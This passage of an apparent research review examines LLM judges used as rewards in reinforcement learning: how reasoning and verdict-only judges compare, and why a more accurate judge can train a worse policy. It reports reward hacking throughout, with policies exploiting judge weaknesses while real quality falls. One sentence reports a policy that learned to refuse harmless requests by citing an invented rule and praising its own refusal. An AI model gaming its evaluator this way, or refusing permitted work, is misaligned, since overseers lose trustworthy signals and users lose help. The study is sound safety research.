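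The slow early rise under the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges may also have been real improvement. Human ratings of the policies after 500 steps, or a test such as IFEval, could have settled this. A developer who stopped training at that point might have had a better policy than any verdict-only judge could train, but would have needed a warning that the next few hundred steps were dangerous.

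### Follow-ups with other standards

In mathematics, a known answer can replace the reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The verdict-only judges were instruction-following models without further training, and they saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 problems outside the training set, over 150 steps of training.

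| Training judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

Every judge accepted more solutions, but the policy never solved more problems at the end than at the start. To compare judges that made different numbers of mistakes to begin with, Wang computed how far each moved toward accepting every wrong solution:

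h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted before training and F the share later on. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, F rose from 0.27 to 0.86, so h was about 0.8. The larger judge had the lower value in each model family, but judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, so the choice of family mattered about as much as size.

A control run that rewarded correct answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points (uncertainty range 1.3 to 9.6), while no judge raised it by more than 3.7 points at any time during training. The smaller policy gained no detectable accuracy from correct rewards either, so the judges can't be blamed for its failure to improve. The weakest judges can be blamed for its collapse, however, because it did not collapse in the control run, which it ended at 32% accuracy.

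Judges that were better at separating right from wrong solutions before training were fooled less deeply. The correlation was −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge, but it is uncertain, with a range from −0.94 to −0.14. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, agreement was a poor predictor. However, all of Wang's judges worked the same way, and none had learned to imitate a reference. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and nobody has yet repeated the work independently.

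The solutions that fooled these judges were ordinary ones with a mistake, such as a wrong final sum. A policy can therefore exploit a verdict-only judge with a less elaborate strategy than the one Liu and colleagues found. Wang tested no reasoning judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught the mistakes.

Liu and colleagues suggest that combining several judges might make them harder to mislead, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that errors that fooled one judge without an answer key also fooled stronger judges and combinations of judges. Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading worked far better, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

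That remedy suits problems with one right answer, but it may not work for open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is already instructed to write its own answer before judging, though it can see both candidates as it writes. The policy trained with the pairwise judge still scored 86.2% there.

A reference judge from a different model family is less likely to share the training judge's weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses such a judge, which is also stronger than the training judge, to check the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar prompts. The paper warns that this judge is still not ground truth, and the warning is justified because GPT-4.1 was misled even though the training judges had not learned from it.

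Other researchers study weaknesses that they already know about. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to observe when a policy began to exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's published weaknesses a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training. Such screening could rule out the worst judges with few resources, but it would help less against a previously unseen strategy that appears only after 700 steps.

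No team seems to have repeated the comparison by Liu and colleagues with human raters or checkable tasks as the standard. People could rate saved versions of the existing policies from before and after the steep rise, without anyone training new judges. The ratings would show how much real improvement the reasoning judges produced before the policies learned to mislead the judges.

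## Creative writing with judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Raychev and colleagues compared reasoning and verdict-only judges on short stories, using judges of five sizes and policies of four sizes, all trained from the Qwen3 family. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the verdict-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak score, which reverses the ranking in the Meta and Yale study. The reference judge was again a language model, and no people rated the stories.

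### From Reddit votes to a trained policy

The labels come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) turned these votes into pairs of a better and a worse story for the same prompt. Stories posted early have more time to collect votes, whatever their quality, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They also required at least ten votes per story and a clear difference between the vote counts, and removed pairs until the winner was the longer story half the time. A small reward model reached only 65% accuracy without the timing rule, and 70% without the length rule, when it mostly picked the longer story.

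The votes pass through two layers of models before they affect a policy:

1. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the story with more votes. This is the reference judge. It gives only a verdict, which saves computation, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.
2. The reference judge labelled about 21,800 further pairs of human-written stories, and the smaller judges learned from its labels. The verdict-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output "A" or "B". The reasoning judges learned through GRPO with outcome supervision, and had no example reasoning to imitate.
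3. Each smaller judge trained policies by online DPO. The judge compared each pair of new stories in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the pair was left out.

The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge on 83.2% of pairs. If its errors were unrelated to those of the reference judge, it would agree with the votes on 69% of pairs (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21), compared with 79% for the reference judge.

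Accuracy falls further when a language model writes the stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best scalar reward model, which was 78% accurate on human stories, to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers chose the supposed best story 57% of the time and the supposed worst 41%, even though the extremes of 64 stories should have been easier to tell apart than two ordinary stories. A judge trained on Reddit votes is evidently much less reliable on machine-written fiction, which is all a policy in training produces.

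### More accurate judges, lower peaks

Reasoning did not always improve judges' accuracy on the fixed pairs. In *LitBench*, generative judges that imitated GPT-4.1's reasoning scored 72%, compared with 78% for the best verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues found that imitating Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised their 4-billion-parameter model only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The reasoning judges later used to train policies were therefore strong by the usual measure, accuracy on the fixed pairs.

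(They also had a bonus for correct verdicts on pairs that the judge usually got right in both orders, but GRPO cancelled it. The bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, and rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1.)

To rate the policies, the reference judge compared stories that they had written at different points in training, and Raychev and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to its verdicts. Elo ratings come from chess. They are Bradley-Terry scores on another scale:

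P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Policies trained with verdict-only judges peaked 126 points higher on average. The formula gives an implied win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−126/400)), so the reference judge would prefer their stories about 67% of the time. The table shows the gaps and implied win rates for all eight settings. A positive gap favours the verdict-only judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap between peaks (Elo) | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
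|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The average of each run's five best snapshots also favours the verdict-only judge in seven settings, by a mean of 107 points, so the pattern does not depend on single lucky snapshots.

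However, the intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling the stored verdicts, which leaves out the variation between training runs. Each setting has only one run per judge. Four of the eight settings also use judges of 4 billion parameters, so if the reasoning judge of that size happened to turn out badly, it could have made four policies worse at once.

Ratings could also jump within a run. In a separate comparison, the rating of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge rose 128 points in ten steps, from 414 to 542, which is about the average gap in the table. The gaps of 41 points are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and those of 269 and 302 are stronger evidence.

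### The decline after the peak

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from peak to end, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. These drops mean that the reference judge would prefer the peak version to the final one 68% of the time for the first group and 59% for the second.

The run in which the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters shows how this happened. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under its training judge but fell from 803 to 502 under the reference judge. The reference ratings imply that a story from the final policy would beat one from step 320 only 15% of the time. The judge's reasoning did not prevent this overoptimization. By then the policy was about level with one whose judge was the same Qwen3 model with no training as a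 judge.

Most runs ended after about 460 steps, and some policies were still improving. For example, both policies trained with 8-billion-parameter judges had their highest rating at step 460. Longer runs might have widened or reversed the verdict-only lead.

### A better judge from fifty steps earlier

Raychev and colleagues saved seven versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during its training and used each to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose steadily:

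| Judge's training step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The version from step 250 nevertheless trained a better policy than the version from step 300.

This is a cleaner test of static accuracy than the comparison between formats. The two versions of the judge have the same base model, labels and training method, and both reason before they decide. The only difference is that one was trained for fifty more steps, which made the judge more accurate but the policy worse.

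The test is also small, comparing only one pair of runs, which used 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000. The paper shows the policies' ratings only in a graph with fitted curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The accuracies differ by just 31 of 1,000 pairs.

Large differences in accuracy did matter. Training the judges raised their policies' peaks from 476 to 961 for the 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and from 542 to 803 for the reasoning judge. So static accuracy can help a developer reject a poor judge, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

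### Larger judges and larger policies

The size of the judge mattered about as much as its format. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, the five best snapshots averaged 1,467 with a verdict-only judge of the same size, 1,513 with one of 8 billion and 1,630 with one of 14 billion. Enlarging the judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. Larger size helped reasoning judges less consistently, and the 14-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one (1,437 against 1,488).

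Raychev and colleagues summarized the 16 policies with a formula in which ratings rise with the logarithm of each size:

| Judge format | Gain from doubling the judge | Gain from doubling the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 136 | 176 |
| Reasoning | 116 | 119 |

The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it describes these runs and shouldn't be used to predict others. Even so, doubling the size of a verdict-only judge added about 107 points, roughly equal to its average advantage over a reasoning judge. A verdict-only judge also writes only a few tokens per comparison, so a developer could probably use a larger one on the same budget. The experiment didn't compare the two formats at equal computation, and doing so would have made the practical case for verdict-only judges clearer.

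Larger policies reached higher ratings with verdict-only judges, but with reasoning judges their ratings began to decline sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With the verdict-only judge, the largest policy kept improving until step 450 and reached 1,736, the highest rating in the comparison.

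Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Huang and colleagues suspected something similar of their mathematics policies. This effect might also explain why only the smallest policy did better with a reasoning judge, though that gap is well within the noise.

The strength of the DPO penalty, β, also had a large effect. In a sweep with a verdict-only judge, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak from about 380 to over 1,100. The main comparison used 0.02, which kept the policies too close to their starting point to score best by the reference standard. Nobody has tested whether the verdict-only judges would keep their lead with a weaker penalty.

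### Stories that all begin the same way

Raychev and colleagues found that highly rated stories could have very little variety. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the winning policy at its peak opened with the same line. Repeated lines were also more common in these stories than in those from the matching reasoning run, although stories converged on a common style under both kinds of judge.

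The reference judge could not penalize this repetition because it compares two stories for one prompt at a time. If an opening line makes the judge more likely to choose a story, reusing that line can raise the policy's rating on almost every comparison. Some of the 135-point gap in this setting may come from one successful opening.

The problem also occurs with scalar reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on the scalar reward model from *LitBench*. The policy's reward rose throughout training, but its score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by step 200. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

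Their remedy uses written feedback. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and describes a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model checks each new story for the habits on the current list, and the reward becomes

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits found in y)

where r_RM is the scalar score. With these penalties the policy peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. The first model reads many stories together, so it can notice repetition that a judge of single pairs would miss. This is a promising use of critiques during training, but the comparison run had only the scalar reward model. Part of the gain may come from the opinions of two additional language models, as with the GPT-3.5 critic in summarization.

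### Format and training method changed together

The verdict-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the two groups differ in training method as well as in whether they reason, as Raychev and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning may have made the rewards worse, but GRPO could have done so without it, for example if the judge learned features that predict the labels on human-written stories but not on stories written by a policy.

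The judges may also have been trained on different amounts of data. At 16 comparisons per step, 300 steps of GRPO cover 4,800 comparisons, while the verdict-only judges could learn from more than 40,000 (each labelled pair in both orders). A judge trained on many more stories might be better at judging unfamiliar ones. The paper doesn't include a verdict-only judge trained with GRPO on the same comparisons, which would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training method.

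### A reference judge of the winners' kind

The reference judge is a Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict. The winning judges are smaller Qwen3 models trained the same way. The winning judges in the Meta and Yale study also resembled its reference judge, whose reasoning they had learned to imitate.

Raychev and colleagues describe one way the resemblance could matter. Fine-tuning may shape a judge's preferences mainly for stories like those in its training data. As the policy changes and its stories become unfamiliar, the judge may revert to the preferences it had before fine-tuning. If the reference judge and the verdict-only judges revert to the same preferences, the policies would earn high ratings without being better. Comparing the reference judge with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in training could test this, but they have not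 done so.

They had a second judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compare stories from four policies, each at its peak. The expected column is calculated from the Elo gaps above.

| Size of the training judges (4B policy) | Verdict-only wins | Expected from the reference judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 | 27 |
| 14B | 25 of 40 | 33 |
| Both | 42 of 80 | 60 |

Raychev and colleagues call the audit inconclusive because 42 wins out of 80 is 52.5%, with an uncertainty range of 41.7% to 63.1%. The audit doesn't establish which policies are better, but the whole range lies below the roughly 75% that the reference judge's ratings imply. Ratings fitted to many opponents need not predict one pairing exactly, but a shortfall of 18 wins is too large to attribute to chance. The second judge does not share the reference judge's strong preference, even though it is also a Qwen3 model that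 gives only a verdict. A judge from another model family might find no advantage.

### Would readers agree?

Other work on stories gives little reason to trust a model in place of readers. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing judges on 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. The best judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Many scalar reward models scored close to chance, and reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones.

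One experiment did use human raters, and its result favours reasoning. In *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper from Alibaba, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter story writer with GRPO, once with a reasoning reward model and once with a scalar one. Annotators preferred the policy trained with the reasoning model 62.7% of the time. But the scalar model was a weak baseline that almost any informative judge should beat. It agreed with professional screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs, close to chance, compared with 68.3% for the reasoning model. The reasoning model had also been trained to imitate explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the comparison didn't include a generative judge that gave only verdicts. The result therefore doesn't contradict that of Raychev and colleagues, who had no scalar judge.

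### Conclusions that do not depend on taste

The finding about static accuracy is least affected by these objections. Judges that agreed more often with the reference judge on fixed pairs trained policies that the reference judge rated lower. Because the reference judge supplied the labels, the accuracy test and the policy ratings, this finding holds even if its judgments of fiction are poor. The checkpoint result shows the same pattern within a single recipe, although both results need repeating with new training runs.

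The evidence is also fairly strong that larger judges raise the reference judge's ratings, because the benefit appeared with both formats and over a wide range of sizes. It is less certain that readers would notice the difference.

These experiments do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, or that verdict-only judges train models to write better stories. Testing the first claim would require comparing judges trained with the same method, and testing the second would require human readers. If readers were as undecided as the second judge, verdict-only judges would still take less compute to run, but a developer would need some other way to stop the policy from opening every story with the same line.

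## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Pairwise accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but a single mistake can decide what a policy learns. Suppose four answers to a prompt differ in true quality, and two judges score them from 1 to 4:

| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
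| Pairs in the right order | – | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Quality of the top answer | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Judge 1's only mistake is ranking Y above Z. Judge 2 puts the three weaker answers in reverse order but ranks Z first. Best-of-4 selection therefore returns an answer of quality 0.3 with the more accurate judge and 0.9 with the less accurate one.

Reinforcement learning leads to the same result more gradually. For a given penalty weight β, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

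π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the starting policy writes all four answers equally often, their average quality is 0.375. As β shrinks, training with judge 1 first raises the average quality to about 0.43, because W and X become rare, and then lowers it toward 0.3 as Y displaces Z. Judge 1 therefore causes overoptimization despite its 83% accuracy. Judge 2 is only 50% accurate, but training with it raises the average quality all the way to 0.9 without overoptimization.

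The example is contrived. How often real judges behave like this depends on which outputs they score wrongly and how the training algorithm uses the scores.

### Answers the judge has not seen

An accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, but the answers a reward model scores during training keep changing. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether anyone had shown that accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts the quality of the resulting policy.

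In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of answers matters. They trained five scalar reward models for a policy built on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The training pairs came from the policy itself for some prompts and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for the rest. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the pairs and served as the reference judge.

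| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate, with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| The reference judge itself | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

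Of the five trained models, the one with none of the policy's answers in its training data was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the answers it would have to score. A developer who relied on UltraFeedback's fixed test would have chosen it. But Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies badly and tended to cause overoptimization.

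This kind of shift is consistent with several failures described earlier. The mathematics verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned did well on genuine attempts but accepted the meaningless answers the policy later wrote. The weaker of the two software verifiers in the SWE-RM study was trained on a different agent's attempts.

Distribution shift explains the creative writing results less well. Both kinds of judge learned from human-written stories and then scored machine-written ones, so the shift would favour verdict-only judges only if it harmed reasoning judges more. Raychev and colleagues could not check whether it did, because they could not reliably match verdicts to individual stories in their stored records.

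### Where accuracy predicted the policy

If shift is a large part of the problem, accuracy should be most informative when the judge scores only answers from the starting model. The two largest tests of reward model benchmarks support this.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones. They also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one fixed model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked across seven other benchmarks.

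The correlation largely disappeared when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO. They used 17 reward models and started from a version of Tulu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A low benchmark score was somewhat predictive of a poor policy, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint over several settings, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as a stable one.

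Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The policy did much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or was trained on different prompts. This is a reason to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own policy, as Malik and colleagues recommend, rather than download the reward model itself.

However, a mismatch between model lines can't explain why verdict-only judges failed in the Meta and Yale study. Those judges were Qwen3 models, and the Qwen3 policy overoptimized against them just as the Llama policy did.

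In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models by having people vote on the policies trained with them. Most of the experiments with generative judges lack such votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), is the source of the PPE Correctness scores quoted earlier. To validate it, they had nine reward models score the same 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained that model with DPO on each reward model's preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

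The best policy scored 1,216 on the site's Elo-like scale, against 1,178 for the untrained model, while four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best single predictor of those scores. The benchmark as a whole correlated with them at 0.77, whereas RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many possible predictors before singling out the best.

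Even here, a more accurate reward model could train a worse policy. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2-Reward picked correct answers over incorrect ones 63% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so 60% of the time. The policy trained with the larger reward model scored 1,173 and the one trained with the smaller scored 1,204, so voters would prefer the second policy's answers about 54% of the time. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but each policy comes from a single training run.

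Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average performance did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak. An average hides such an area if the reward model does well elsewhere.

Neither team trained a policy with a generative judge, although such judges did well on both benchmarks. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, agreed with 67.7% of the human preferences in Preference Proxy Evaluations, compared with 66.6% for the best of the nine reward models. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5, well above the range in which Malik and colleagues saw PPO results level off. It is still unknown whether that extra accuracy would produce a better policy.

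### Scores that are too close together

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a perfectly accurate reward model improved a policy more slowly than less accurate models did. They made this reward model by moving the reference judge's scores closer together without changing their order. It was therefore as accurate on new answers as on old ones, so distribution shift can't explain the policy's slow progress.

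They explain this by the reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers that the policy actually writes. For a prompt x, it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ]

If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

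V^(−1/3)

This holds for both the reward used in training and the reference judge's reward. When the scores are close together, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly because its rate of change is also small.

Suppose a third judge ranks the four answers from the opening example perfectly but gives them scores of 2.49, 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52. The gaps are a hundredth as large as those between 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the variance is 10,000 times smaller. All else being equal, the minimum training time is about 22 times as long.

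In the experiments, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with improvement on the reference standard after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28 with that improvement, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation may not be typical.

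Reward variance affects how fast a policy learns more than where it ends up. In the first two passes, some of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than the reference judge's own scores did, because they spread the scores of the policy's answers more widely. With longer training, the policies trained on these models levelled off sooner and could decline. Accuracy still mattered in the later stages of training.

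GRPO changes this argument because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores. A GRPO policy would therefore learn as much from the third judge's scores of 2.49 to 2.52 as from scores of 1 to 4 in the same order. Razin and colleagues used RLOO in this experiment, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also ran GRPO, but to confirm a different claim, that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

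With GRPO, scores that are close together cause noisy learning instead of slow learning. If the true differences within a group have variance S and the judge's random errors have variance N, the share of the advantages' variance that reflects real quality is

S / (S + N)

When CE-RM-4B graded the same answer repeatedly under one set of criteria, its grades had a variance of 0.18. If the true grades in a group also had a variance of only 0.18, half the variance in the grades used to train the policy would be noise. RLOO would make a small update from such a group, while GRPO would scale the update up to full size.

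The theorem therefore explains little about the two 2026 studies. Liu and colleagues used GRPO and avoided many ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using a whole number. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, which records only which story won. However, normalization may have made one failure worse. Late in the runs with verdict-only judges, most policies received nearly the maximum score on everything, and GRPO would have magnified any remaining small differences.

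### Which errors do damage

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined what happens to a policy when a judge gives particular answers the wrong score. Their theory covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. In its simplest form, each answer y has a parameter of its own that sets its probability, and the parameter changes at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

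where V now stands for the policy's current average score. An answer gains ground only if it scores above this average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. The effect of an error follows from these two factors:

| The judge's error | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the highest score | Harmful, because the policy can converge on it |
| A bad but common answer scores above average, though below the best answer | Harmful, because the policy can stall there |
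| An answer gets a wrong score that is below average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| A rare answer gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Potentially helpful, because the policy moves past it |

In the opening example, judge 1 makes only one mistake, but it is the most harmful kind. Judge 2 ranks X and Y in the wrong order, which does little damage because it scores both below its average of 2.5. Its score of 3 for W does slow the policy's learning.

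The least intuitive kind of reward error is one that helps training. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%. Its average reward is −0.62. Each answer's parameter grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time. If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer's parameter then grows at 0.020, while the mediocre answer's shrinks slightly. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The benefit depends on the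 two answers being dissimilar, since learning the mediocre answer may otherwise help the policy find the best one.

Their result on rare answers helps to explain why some failures appear so late. Suppose the judge and the reference disagree only on a set of answers E. Policies trained on the two rewards stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if

π_start(E) ≤ 2ε / ( Δ · exp(10B²T) )

where Δ is the largest disagreement and B the largest length of the vectors that represent the answers. With B = 1, each additional unit of time makes the permitted starting probability about 22,000 times smaller. The bound is very cautious and can't predict when a real run will fail. But it does mean that an error that makes no difference in a short run can spoil a long one.

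This may be why the policies in Huang and colleagues' study and the Meta and Yale study took hundreds of steps to find answers that their judges wrongly rewarded. In the Meta and Yale study, the Llama policy learned to refuse harmless requests by citing an invented rule, and then to praise its own refusal. The starting model would rarely have written such an answer. An accuracy test made of ordinary answers contains almost none like it, so a judge can score well on the test and still reward them.

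To see whether the theory could improve accuracy tests, Shang and colleagues revised the accuracy measure so that a ranking error didn't count if every rejected answer scored below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each and repeating every run three times. The revised measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But even its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, and for some policies the correlations were negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. They again used a reward model as the reference for measuring improvement, though using a GPT model as the judge gave similar results.

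In a second application, Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Evidently, a policy can stall on mediocre answers even with GRPO's normalization. Partial credit from a judge, like SWE-RM's scores for failed patches, may therefore help or hurt, depending on how often the policy already succeeds.

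### Why the two reference-judge studies disagree

The two controlled studies of 2026 ranked reasoning and verdict-only judges in opposite orders, but they differed in much more than the task:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instruction following | Short stories |
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b as released, which reasons first | Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on Reddit votes, verdict only |
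| What the judges learned to do | Mainly score one answer from 0 to 9 | Choose the better of two stories |
| Texts the judges learned from | Answers by various language models | Stories by people |
| Training of verdict-only judges | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
| Policy training | GRPO, normally without a KL penalty | Online DPO with β = 0.02 |
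| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Policies | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 4B to 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B |
| Judges with the better policies, by the reference standard | Reasoning | Verdict-only, in seven of eight settings |

The row on how the reasoning judges were trained explains much of the contradiction, because Liu and colleagues also saw policies overoptimize when their reasoning judges were trained only on outcomes. Comparing the studies suggests that such a judge makes a poor reward, but neither team tested this across both tasks. The judge may also be only relatively poor, since in creative writing an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge came close to its verdict-only counterpart.

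Raychev and colleagues suggest that outcome supervision may teach a judge reasoning that works only on the training answers. The R-Align experiments are consistent with this, since outcome supervision made one judge's critiques worse. But a verdict-only judge can also learn features that fail on new answers, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why a judge that reasons would be the worse choice.

In both studies, the winning judges resembled the reference judge in format as well as in the ways noted earlier. Reasoning judges won when the reference judge reasoned, and verdict-only judges won when it didn't. The shared format may have helped them win, but this is again an inference from the comparison, and with two studies the match could be a coincidence.

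A shared format can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained on outcomes alone had the same format as gpt-oss-120b, yet its ratings of the policies trained with them still fell. In the creative writing study, the larger Qwen3 model used as a second judge was also verdict-only, but it didn't show the reference judge's strong preference. The winners' training also tied them more closely to their reference, which may matter more than a shared format.

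An experiment that separates these explanations would start with one set of labels and train four judges of the same size from the same base model:

1. a verdict-only judge trained by supervised fine-tuning
2. a verdict-only judge trained with GRPO
3. a reasoning judge trained with GRPO alone
4. a reasoning judge that first imitates a strong model unrelated to the reference, then trains with GRPO

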